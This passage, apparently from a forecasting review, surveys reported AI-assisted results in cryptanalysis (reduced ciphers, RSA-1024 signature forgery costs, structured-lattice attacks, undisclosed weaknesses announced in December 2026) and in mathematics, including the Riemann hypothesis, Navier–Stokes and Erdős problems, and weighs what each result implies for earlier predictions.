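MiniMax also went beyond the benchmark with ARADI, a 16-round cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2024. According to 高, MIM extended the best attack from five rounds to eight, recovering the key in as little as 2.4 seconds, and improved theoretical attacks on nine to 12 rounds. The five-round figure presumably refers to practical attacks, since earlier theoretical attacks already went past five rounds. A cryptographer whom 高 consulted thought it was too early to call the cipher broken.

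In a public challenge based on McEliece, a public-key system from 1978, MIM recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them for the first time. MiniMax puts the largest speed-up over earlier programs at 43,400 times. 高 illustrates this with a drop from 9.2 hours to 1.8 seconds, which is a factor of only about 18,400, so the larger figure must come from a different comparison.

MiniMax released its papers and code, so others can run the attacks. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that the results cover research designs, old competition entries and challenge problems, and do not establish attacks on AES, RSA or SHA-256. The consequences were more immediate for HAWK. Its designers withdrew it from NIST's competition the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to 高.

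### Weakened versions as a ladder

In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, are more hopeful about weakened problems, which they treat as steps toward harder ones. Their AI agents first have to find an attack small enough to run. A successful run shows that the mathematics behind the attack is sound, and the researchers can use the attack as a tested starting point for a harder version.

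The approach produced 13 practical results on reduced versions of Keccak and AES for under $1,000 in language-model costs, excluding the computing needed to run the attacks. One result was a collision in a smaller version of Keccak with six rounds, compared with 24 in the SHA-3 standard. The collision solved a public challenge that had been open for 15 years.

The ladder is less useful for forecasting. Success on one rung can confirm that the researchers have counted everything correctly, but it may not show how far away the next rung is. Waterfall was broken at full strength four months after its hard variant, but most of the other schemes whose weakened versions were broken in July have no reported full-strength attack.

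Another result from Liu and colleagues shows how easily people could misread an attack on a weakened scheme. They report a collision on seven-round AES-128 that takes 9.17 seconds to find on a laptop, while Claude's July attack on the same number of rounds needs about 2^89 steps. The gap arises because Liu and colleagues attacked a hash function built from AES, where there is no secret key to find. Their result does not help an attacker read an encrypted message, even one encrypted with only seven rounds.

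## RSA-1024, lattices and the December 2026 warning about cryptography in use

Until November 2026, most published AI attacks were on ciphers with rounds removed, keys too small for real use, or designs that had never become standards. Between 6 November and 5 December, AI companies announced results on three targets closer to everyday use: an old RSA key size, the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and some cryptography now in use that the companies have not named.

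### Google DeepMind's work on 1,024-bit RSA

RSA keys in use today are almost always 2,048 bits or longer, but 1,024-bit keys were once considered full strength. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that NIST has long barred people from making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still lets them verify old signatures. A result on RSA-1024 is therefore both an experiment on a scaled-down problem and a warning to anyone who never upgraded.

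Factoring was already approaching 1,024 bits. In September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). By the formula that Lenstra and colleagues use, a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, but a 2,048-bit number would take about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one.

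Google DeepMind announced its findings on 6 November. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the company's AI agents worked under human guidance, and the team included two leading specialists, Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, and Emmanuel Thomé of the French research institute Inria. Thomé had helped set the factoring records of 2019 and 2020. By contrast, the researcher who ran Claude's attack on HAWK was not an expert on lattices.

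The first finding concerns digital signatures. Most systems pad a message to a standard size with fixed data before signing it. Experts knew that this padding makes signatures harder to forge, but not how much it helps when an attacker can get a device to sign data they chose. DeepMind found that padding stops helping once the attacker controls about half of the signed block.

In September, other researchers had forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key using 1,380 core-years of computing, without recovering the private key. Schneier pointed out in a blog post, *New Attack Against RSA*, that the method dated from 2007 and worked only on signatures without padding, which is not how people generally use RSA. The target was thus weaker than modern RSA in two ways, with a short key and no padding. DeepMind's finding makes it less reassuring that the attack worked only without padding, at least for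 devices that let an outsider choose enough of the block.

DeepMind's agents then repeated the September attack on the same key using 391 core-years of computation; the original had used about 3.5 times as much. Two agents wrote roughly 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs. Antipov attributes the reduction mainly to better programming and organisation, not a new way of attacking RSA. The calculation took 3.2 days instead of five months, but most of that difference came from having more processors, so comparing the calendar times would make the improvement look more than ten times as large as it was.

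The team reported two larger gains, but both are estimates:

| Task, with 1,024-bit keys | Reported gain | How DeepMind tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a signature without padding, as in the September attack | 3.5 times less computing | Ran it to the end against a simulated signing device |
| Forge a signature when the attacker controls only a 32-byte fingerprint | About 1,600 times | Theoretical estimate, not run at realistic sizes |
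| Factor each additional key in a large batch | About 30 times | Mathematical model, not yet programmed |

The batch method begins with a shared calculation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, so it does not help someone who wants to break only one. The forgery requires about four billion signatures on chosen data, and this form of it does not work on a device that computes the message's fingerprint itself. The team did not attack any real system, and for padded signatures with a 64-byte fingerprint, which fills half the block, it checked only the mathematical conversion and did not carry out a full forgery.

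None of this breaks 2,048-bit RSA, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of that size and above remain secure. The work is strongest as evidence of AI's engineering ability, because the agents built and debugged a large computation that anyone can compare with the September one. It is weaker evidence that AI can do cryptanalysis unaided. WATTBA credits the agents with finding the new methods, but Heninger and Thomé were on the team, so an outsider cannot tell how much the agents would have found alone.

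### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, containing results that an internal research version of Claude had found. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack for quantum computers and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier.

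The attack applies to structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern. The pattern makes encryption more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. Systems that use unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern, are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

CIRG called the significance of the attack "asymptotic", meaning it lies in how the work grows as the problem gets larger. An attack can be a breakthrough in this sense and still be useless in practice. Suppose, for example, that the old method takes 2^(n/2) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n^(1,000 × log₂ n) steps. The second formula has the same general shape as the cost of Anthropic's algorithm, but the 1,000 is made up.

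| Size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^64,000 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^256,000 steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2^524,288 steps | 2^400,000 steps |

The new method starts to take fewer steps than the other at a size of about 764,000, where each takes about 2^382,000 steps. Neither is remotely feasible at that size, which is why computer scientists call algorithms like the new one galactic.

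The new attack is also poorly suited to the real standards because its advantage appears as each structured component of the lattice grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components. CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. They found that even 2^1,000 would be far too few against the smallest versions of the standards.

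Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The invented example shows why both can be true. If someone improved the new method so that the 1,000 became a 1, it would take only 2^64 steps at size 256, against 2^128 for the old method. An improvement that large may be impossible. But cryptographers had believed that the work of breaking structured lattices grew much faster than it does, and a standard meant to last for decades has to stay secure against improvements that nobody has made yet. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and considers it an open question whether the improvements will reduce the work needed to break the standards.

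CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that are separate from Anthropic's. They run on ordinary computers, and their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG counts these failures, together with the supporting papers, as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Claude tried. The group asked AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems resisted attack and how much effort each received. Anthropic's July announcement had left out most of this.

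CIRG still recommended moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break older public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires. The lattice attack may never become practical, but CIRG advised precautions that require little effort: choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making schemes easy to replace.

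### Rumours and a backlash

Public reaction began before anyone had seen the papers. Over the preceding weekend, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to an unpublished CIRG statement, and Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. The following Monday, Germany's information security agency said its experts were reviewing such claims, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result, had already said it did not concern RSA.

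After that build-up, a quantum attack that no conceivable machine could run looked like an anticlimax. Matishak and Martin describe a backlash among security experts, who pointed out that useful quantum computers are still years away and that the papers left RSA untouched. This was a fair response to the rumours, but as a judgement of the research it missed what had changed. The cryptographers on the review group also thought the attack posed no practical threat, but they recommended prioritising alternatives to structured lattices, even if these were somewhat less efficient.

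The critics were right about the lattice papers, but the papers did not show that AI companies had found nothing worrying about cryptography in use. Some readers may have drawn that conclusion anyway, and the December 2026 warning contradicted it two days later.

### The warnings of 2 and 5 December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. They wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. They added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

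The NSA used stronger language in its own notice, describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. They may differ mainly in timescale. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so a weakness that nobody can use today could still endanger a message that must stay secret for 20 years.

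At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI ruled this out in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, unlike the coding errors that produced many of the wins in CryptanalysisBench. The companies said the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

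The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, provided outside confirmation. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but he saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). His confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, since they benefit from looking capable. However, Whitehouse did not explain how anyone had checked the discovery, and a government briefing does not replace a paper that other cryptographers can examine.

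The companies' plans are also some evidence that they take the findings seriously. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Under an executive order from June, US agencies have until 2030 to move the encryption on their most important systems and until 2031 to move signatures. Migrating early takes money and engineering time, so it is stronger evidence than a press release. It isn't conclusive, because the threat from quantum computers is a good reason to migrate anyway.

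Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse was imminent. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, also rejects the word "cracked", but concludes that current systems are less secure than people had expected and will stay secure for less time. These readings are consistent, because a newly found weakness can show that a system's security margin is smaller than believed even if nobody can break the system.

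### What is not public

The companies have restricted access to the findings. As of 6 December, they had not published:

- which algorithms have the weaknesses, or whether the two companies found the same ones
- which key sizes the weaknesses affect
- how much work an attack would take, and how much it would have taken before
- whether anyone has run an attack to completion, on a full-strength system or a smaller one
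- the methods, the exact dates of discovery and the models involved
- how much the researchers helped, and how much computing they used
- which other systems the models tried and failed to weaken

The phrase "no immediate threat" doesn't fill these gaps, because it could describe either a theoretical attack that nobody can run or a practical one that very few people know about.

The NSA's guidance is also poor evidence of which encryption methods, if any, have been weakened. The agency told operators to find and remove several widely used methods, but it did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them, and none had been approved for national security systems. The guidance allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. The agency might have given much the same advice because of quantum computers alone.

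### Scoring the July forecasts

The narrower of Aumasson's two July forecasts was that language models won't break symmetric cryptography, and nothing published since contradicts it. The forecast doesn't cover RSA or the lattice standards, which are public-key systems. Meta's December results on AEGIS-128L, a symmetric cipher, covered only reduced rounds. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so their statement isn't evidence for or against the forecast. Four months is also a very short time in which to test a claim that something will never happen.

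His reasoning held up better than the timing alone would suggest. He relied partly on symmetric ciphers' lack of rich mathematical structure. The lattice attack gains its advantage from algebraic structure, and Claude found no comparable attack on lattices without that structure. This supports the principle that structure helps attackers, but both kinds of lattice are used in public-key cryptography, so the comparison doesn't test the principle on a symmetric cipher.

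The broad forecast was that language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes". DeepMind's work does not refute it, because 1,024-bit RSA is obsolete and people had already forged signatures for the same key. The lattice papers do not refute it either, because their attack on the standards is weaker than known attacks. The withheld findings might refute it, but nobody can tell without knowing what resources an attack would require.

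Aumasson devised his vocabulary for symmetric ciphers, but it offers a way to judge the broad forecast once the details come out. If the companies publish an attack near 2^80 operations, his threshold for "broken", on a scheme at a size that standards bodies still recommend, the forecast was wrong. If the attack takes 2^110, the forecast was correct as worded, though most people who relied on it in July would feel misled. If the weakness affects only a size that people should already have retired, the forecast holds up better.

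The forecast is still undecided, but it should look less likely than it did in July, because two companies separately finding new mathematical weaknesses in cryptography in use is more probable if AI will break an established scheme than if it won't. How much less likely depends mostly on the missing details. The statement doesn't prove a break, but it justifies some change to the forecast even before a paper appears.

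Green's view in July that public-key cryptography was the more promising target has held up fairly well. The most consequential published results since then concern public-key systems. HAWK's designers withdrew it, and Anthropic lowered its confidence in the mathematics behind two current standards. But outside public-key cryptography, AI also broke full-strength versions of neglected hash functions such as Waterfall and extended attacks on reduced versions of several ciphers. Researchers may also have focused on public-key systems because they shared Green's expectation. A proper test would require comparable effort on both kinds of system and a record of failed attempts.

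Anthropic's warning in July that progress might not level off also looks sound. Within about four months, its models went from attacks on weakened ciphers and a candidate signature scheme to a result that changed the theory of structured lattices. The withheld findings also suggest continued progress, but without dates or details, readers cannot tell how fast the models improved. Some of the apparent progress may come from researchers choosing more important targets.

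Knowing in July that Claude had sped up an attack on seven-round AES would not have helped anyone guess which deployed systems had weaknesses. It did help in judging whether AI could find things that specialists had missed, and the autumn's results agreed with July's on that point. The models' research ability carried over from the weakened problems, but the attacks themselves did not.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a bolder prediction. He wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and that some of the algorithms would break cryptosystems already in use. Zvi thinks people misread this prediction in a way that fed the November rumours. The existence of withheld findings supports much of the first claim. Confirming the second would take a break of a cryptosystem in use, and so far the companies have reported only weaknesses.

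## Mathematics: special cases, better bounds and full solutions

Nobody can yet check the boldest forecasts about cryptography, because AI companies have published so little about the weaknesses they found. Mathematics offers better test cases. AI produced partial results on two of its most famous problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and then helped solve each in full within about a year.

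One way mathematicians weaken a problem is to prove special cases. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fermat proved it for n = 4, and by 1993 mathematicians had used computers to confirm it for every n up to four million. Mathematicians also prove bounds, which limit how badly a conjecture could fail, and simplify equations until they can solve them.

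These results are theorems themselves, but they may contribute nothing to the full proof. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 by connecting the theorem to elliptic curves, and he did not use the four million cases. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a method will never prove the full theorem, and they call such an obstacle a barrier.

### Why prime gaps stopped at 246

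The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. It was the first proof of any fixed limit, and Zhang had not tried to make the number small. An online collaboration called Polymath soon reduced the limit to 4,680. James Maynard then used a different method to reach 600, and by the spring of 2014 a second Polymath project had reached 246.

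The limit fell by a factor of about 285,000 in a year, then stayed at 246 for more than a decade. A forecaster following the trend of that year would have wrongly expected a proof of the full conjecture almost immediately.

All these proofs use sieves, which remove the multiples of small primes and estimate how many numbers remain. Sieves alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, a limitation called the parity problem. They therefore cannot separate primes, which have one prime factor, from products of two large primes, which have two. When a sieve is used to find twin primes, it cannot rule out that, beyond some point, every remaining pair includes a number that is a product of two primes.

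Polymath showed that a strong, unproved assumption about how evenly the primes are distributed would reduce the limit from 246 to 6. The parity problem prevents the method from going below 6 even with that assumption, but it doesn't explain why progress stopped at 246. Getting from 246 to 6 thus requires better information about primes, and getting from 6 to 2 requires a different kind of argument.

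In 2013, it was right to forecast that Zhang's bound on gaps between primes would fall quickly, because it left so much room for improvement. A year later, it was right to forecast a long wait for further progress. Nobody could have recognized this change from the bounds alone, but specialists knew about the parity problem all along.

### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of these zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on a vertical line called the critical line.

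The zeros matter because each one adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how fast the ripple grows. A zero on the critical line, where the real part is 0.5, adds a ripple of roughly x^0.5, while a zero with real part 0.6 would add one of roughly x^0.6, which is 100 times as large when x is 10^20.

For a century, mathematicians tried to prove that at least some share of the zeros lie on the line. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, gives the history up to the summer of 2026:

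| Year | Who | Share of zeros proved to lie on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Hardy | Infinitely many, but no fixed share |
| 1942 | Selberg | Some fixed share above zero |
| 1974 | Levinson | More than 33.3% |
| 1989 | Conrey | More than 40% |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude | 67.25% |
| November 2026 | Alpöge, with Claude | All |

Between 1974 and 2020 the record rose by about eight percentage points. At that pace, reaching 67% would have taken another 140 years. The jump was even larger than it looks, because Claude's figure counts only zeros on the line that are also simple, meaning they occur once rather than several times at the same point. The previous record for that stricter count was 40.8%.

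### How Claude reached two thirds

The result came from a failed attempt on the full problem. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical tests and reviewed one another's work. After that, the human contribution was mostly encouragement, as with the AES attack.

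Claude's argument builds on one that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973, which assumed the Riemann hypothesis and proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. Suppose there are N zeros up to some height, counting repeats, and each copy of a zero that occurs m times scores 2 − m. A simple zero then scores 1 and a repeated one scores zero or less, so the total score is at most the number of simple zeros. Montgomery showed that the values of m, added over all N copies, come to at most about (4/3)N. The total score is therefore at least about 2N − (4/3)N, or two thirds of N.

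He obtained the 4/3 from a sum over all pairs of zeros by discarding the pairs of different zeros. This step required each discarded pair to contribute zero or more, which he knew only by assuming the hypothesis. Pairs that include a zero off the line can contribute negative amounts. Other mathematicians had recently evaluated the sum without assuming the hypothesis, so the negative terms were the last obstacle. Lamzouri explains that no choice of weights makes every term positive for all possible positions of the zeros.

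Claude got around this by handling all the zeros together in one large matrix. Each zero on the line contributes something positive to the matrix, while each pair of zeros off the line contributes one positive part and one negative part. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, who verified the proof, describe the inequality that gives a lower bound from the matrix as a whole:

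simple zeros on the line ≥ 4N − 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N,

apart from an error that becomes negligible as N grows. A better choice of weights replaces 4/3 with about 1.3275, which gives 67.25%.

So the barrier to one approach, making every term positive, did not prevent a proof of the theorem. Specialists had identified the missing step and asked what would follow from removing it. Lamzouri published a simpler proof within weeks of Claude's, which suggests that the problem was ripe for progress, much as HAWK had been.

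### Could the same method reach 100%?

Alpöge and Furman show that no argument of this type can get past about 68.2%. Going further would require results that nobody had proved about how often primes occur at given distances from each other.

Alpöge and Furman describe a more basic obstacle: "Nothing in the method distinguishes between 'two thirds' and 'all'." The facts behind the method are also true of some related functions that do have zeros off their critical lines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from those facts alone would therefore also prove, falsely, that these functions have no such zeros.

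Even a proof that the share is 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. The share is a limit as one counts more and more zeros, and it can be 100% even if there are infinitely many exceptions. Suppose the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and every later square-numbered zero were off the line. These exceptions would make up 0.1% of the first million zeros and 0.0001% of the first trillion, so the share on the line would tend to 100% even though the hypothesis was false.

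Later papers are consistent with the method being near its limit. Besides recovering the 67.25%, Lamzouri proved that at least 88.76% of zeros are simple, on the critical line, or both. In October, *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raised that figure to just over 88.88%.

Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and observers rightly came to the same conclusion. Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. The magazine's article, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, went further and said that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

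That was reasonable as a statement about the mathematics, but as a forecast of when someone would prove the hypothesis, it didn't account for the change in the AI. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that the result was further evidence that AI could do interesting research, beyond solving the specific problems people give it. Someone who accepted both Maynard's point and Sutherland's should have seen almost no chance of a proof by extending the bound, but a somewhat higher chance of AI finding an unrelated route.

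### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had verified the bound, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also proves the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. He published it without a conventional paper, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, the proof-checking program also used to help verify the AES attack.

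Checking the proof took about a day, compared with nearly a month for the AES attack. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on 21 November, after dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

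Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports his own successful checks. He also describes a rewritten version, about 76,000 lines long, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted five days after the original. The new version is shorter by a factor of more than 200 but still not easy to understand. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November, and he still took the central inequality from the Lean code.

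The proof does not run through the share of zeros on the line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides it into three steps:

1. Prove an upper bound on certain sums over prime powers, which holds throughout long stretches of the number line.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push those sums above the bound.
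3. Use the symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero on the right with one on the left, to conclude that every zero is on the line.

The first step is the hard part, and its approach goes back to work on a different weakened version of the problem. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument in 1969. He constructed a function with a repeated zero at each point of the curve. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have in total, so the curve cannot have too many points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, and the new proof constructs one using long chains of a construction called a theta lift.

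So the finite-field version led to the proof of the hypothesis, even though the partial result covering two thirds of the zeros looked numerically closest. The finite-field version concerned different objects, but it came with a complete proof whose mechanism someone could try to copy. Mathematicians had hoped to do that for decades, so knowing which result to build on would not have told a forecaster how long it would take.

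### How surprised should forecasters have been?

Most people expected a proof to take longer. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

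One outcome cannot show that the 10% estimate was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. But by then there was much better evidence than the bound. OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, in September and had released hundreds of results at once in October. A full solution to one famous problem is a better guide to AI's chances on another than a partial result that experts know cannot be extended.

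The bound and the proof also involved different amounts of human expertise. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Sumner's experiment gives this argument some support, because Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when its only guidance was encouragement. But the experiment was a weak test, because Claude produced only 31 million output tokens, about 3% of what it used on AES. The bound is better evidence of what Claude can do without expert direction, and the proof is better evidence of what it can do with an excellent mathematician.

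The proof also complicates the usual reasoning about barriers. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, a commenter on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked why P versus NP should remain unsolved much longer. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The commenter imagined a proof that was just a very long combination of existing ideas. The Riemann proof looks somewhat like that. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

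Computer scientists have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP, which was still open in late November. These proofs are a good reason to doubt any progress that relies on those techniques, but they don't help much in predicting when the problem will be solved, because they don't cover other methods.

### Fluids with and without viscosity

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth a flow, so researchers often study simpler equations without it, such as the Euler equations, where singularities should be easier to find.

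In September 2025, Google DeepMind and a group of academic mathematicians announced that they had used neural networks to find new singularities in three simplified settings: a one-dimensional model, a model of flow through porous material, and a problem closely related to the Euler equations for a fluid next to a wall. They used the networks to search for self-similar solutions, which keep the same shape while shrinking towards a point.

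Many of the new singularities were unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting conditions would prevent them from forming. An ordinary simulation is very unlikely to find one, because its rounding errors would disturb the flow. Mathematicians expected any singularities in the full equations, without a wall, to be unstable too, so DeepMind had at least worked on the relevant kind of singularity. The solutions were extremely accurate numerical approximations meant as a starting point for computer-assisted proofs, and none was a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations.

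A year later, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to a September blog post copied on bubbles.town, the company had fully formalized its results in Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on the DeepMind project, had posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. They were holding back a result on singularities in an equation with weakened viscosity because Lean had not finished checking it. News of work on a weakened version and on the full problem thus came out within hours of each other, and a dispute over credit followed. On 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of the full problem, according to Williams.

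The DeepMind singularities do not seem to have been the main route. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had earlier constructed singularities without using self-similar solutions. The DeepMind result should have made a forecaster in September 2025 a little more confident that AI would contribute to the problem. It was much weaker evidence about whether viscosity prevents singularities, because the simplified equations left viscosity out, and it gave no grounds for expecting a solution within a year.

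### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

A result can also solve an easier problem than claimed without anyone noticing at first. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems.

GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

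GPT-5 had succeeded at searching the literature, which is useful and sometimes difficult because an old paper may describe the same problem in different terms. But this was almost no evidence that it could prove new theorems. This is also why the checks on the Riemann bound mattered. Claude downloaded 54 papers to make sure that nobody had already proved the bound, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the work.

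The correct response to Bloom's explanation was to return to whatever one had believed before the original claim. The episode was not evidence that AI could not do original mathematics, though some people may have treated it that way, because it involved a success at a different task that had been mislabelled. Seven months later, an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem that really was open.

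### Two famous conjectures that were false

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős showed that in a suitable grid the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. For decades mathematicians tried to prove this by lowering the upper bound on the number of pairs. Their best bound, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), still far above the conjecture.

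In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. Williams describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The disproof settles the conjecture but doesn't determine the true maximum.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, had been disproved by July. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that the map as a whole can then be reversed, also by polynomial formulas.

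A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more variables. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it takes only the algebra needed to compute the Jacobian determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

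The conjecture is false, although proofs of special cases had seemed to be steps towards a general proof. Mathematicians had proved it for lists of any length with formulas of degree two, and for pairs of numbers with formulas up to degree 100. They had chosen these cases because they could handle them, so the cases were not a fair sample. The counterexample does not settle the conjecture for pairs.

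Each result settles a conjecture as mathematicians had posed it, so neither needs the caution that applies to a bound or a toy equation. Forecasters could still wonder how far the ability extended, because both results were disproofs. These needed only a suitable construction, whereas the Riemann hypothesis needed an argument covering infinitely many zeros. In July it was reasonable to think that AI would be better at finding counterexamples than at building long proofs, but this was much harder to believe by the end of November.

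### Elliptic curves of rank 32

An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A geometric rule takes two points on the curve whose coordinates are fractions and produces another such point. The rank of the curve is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

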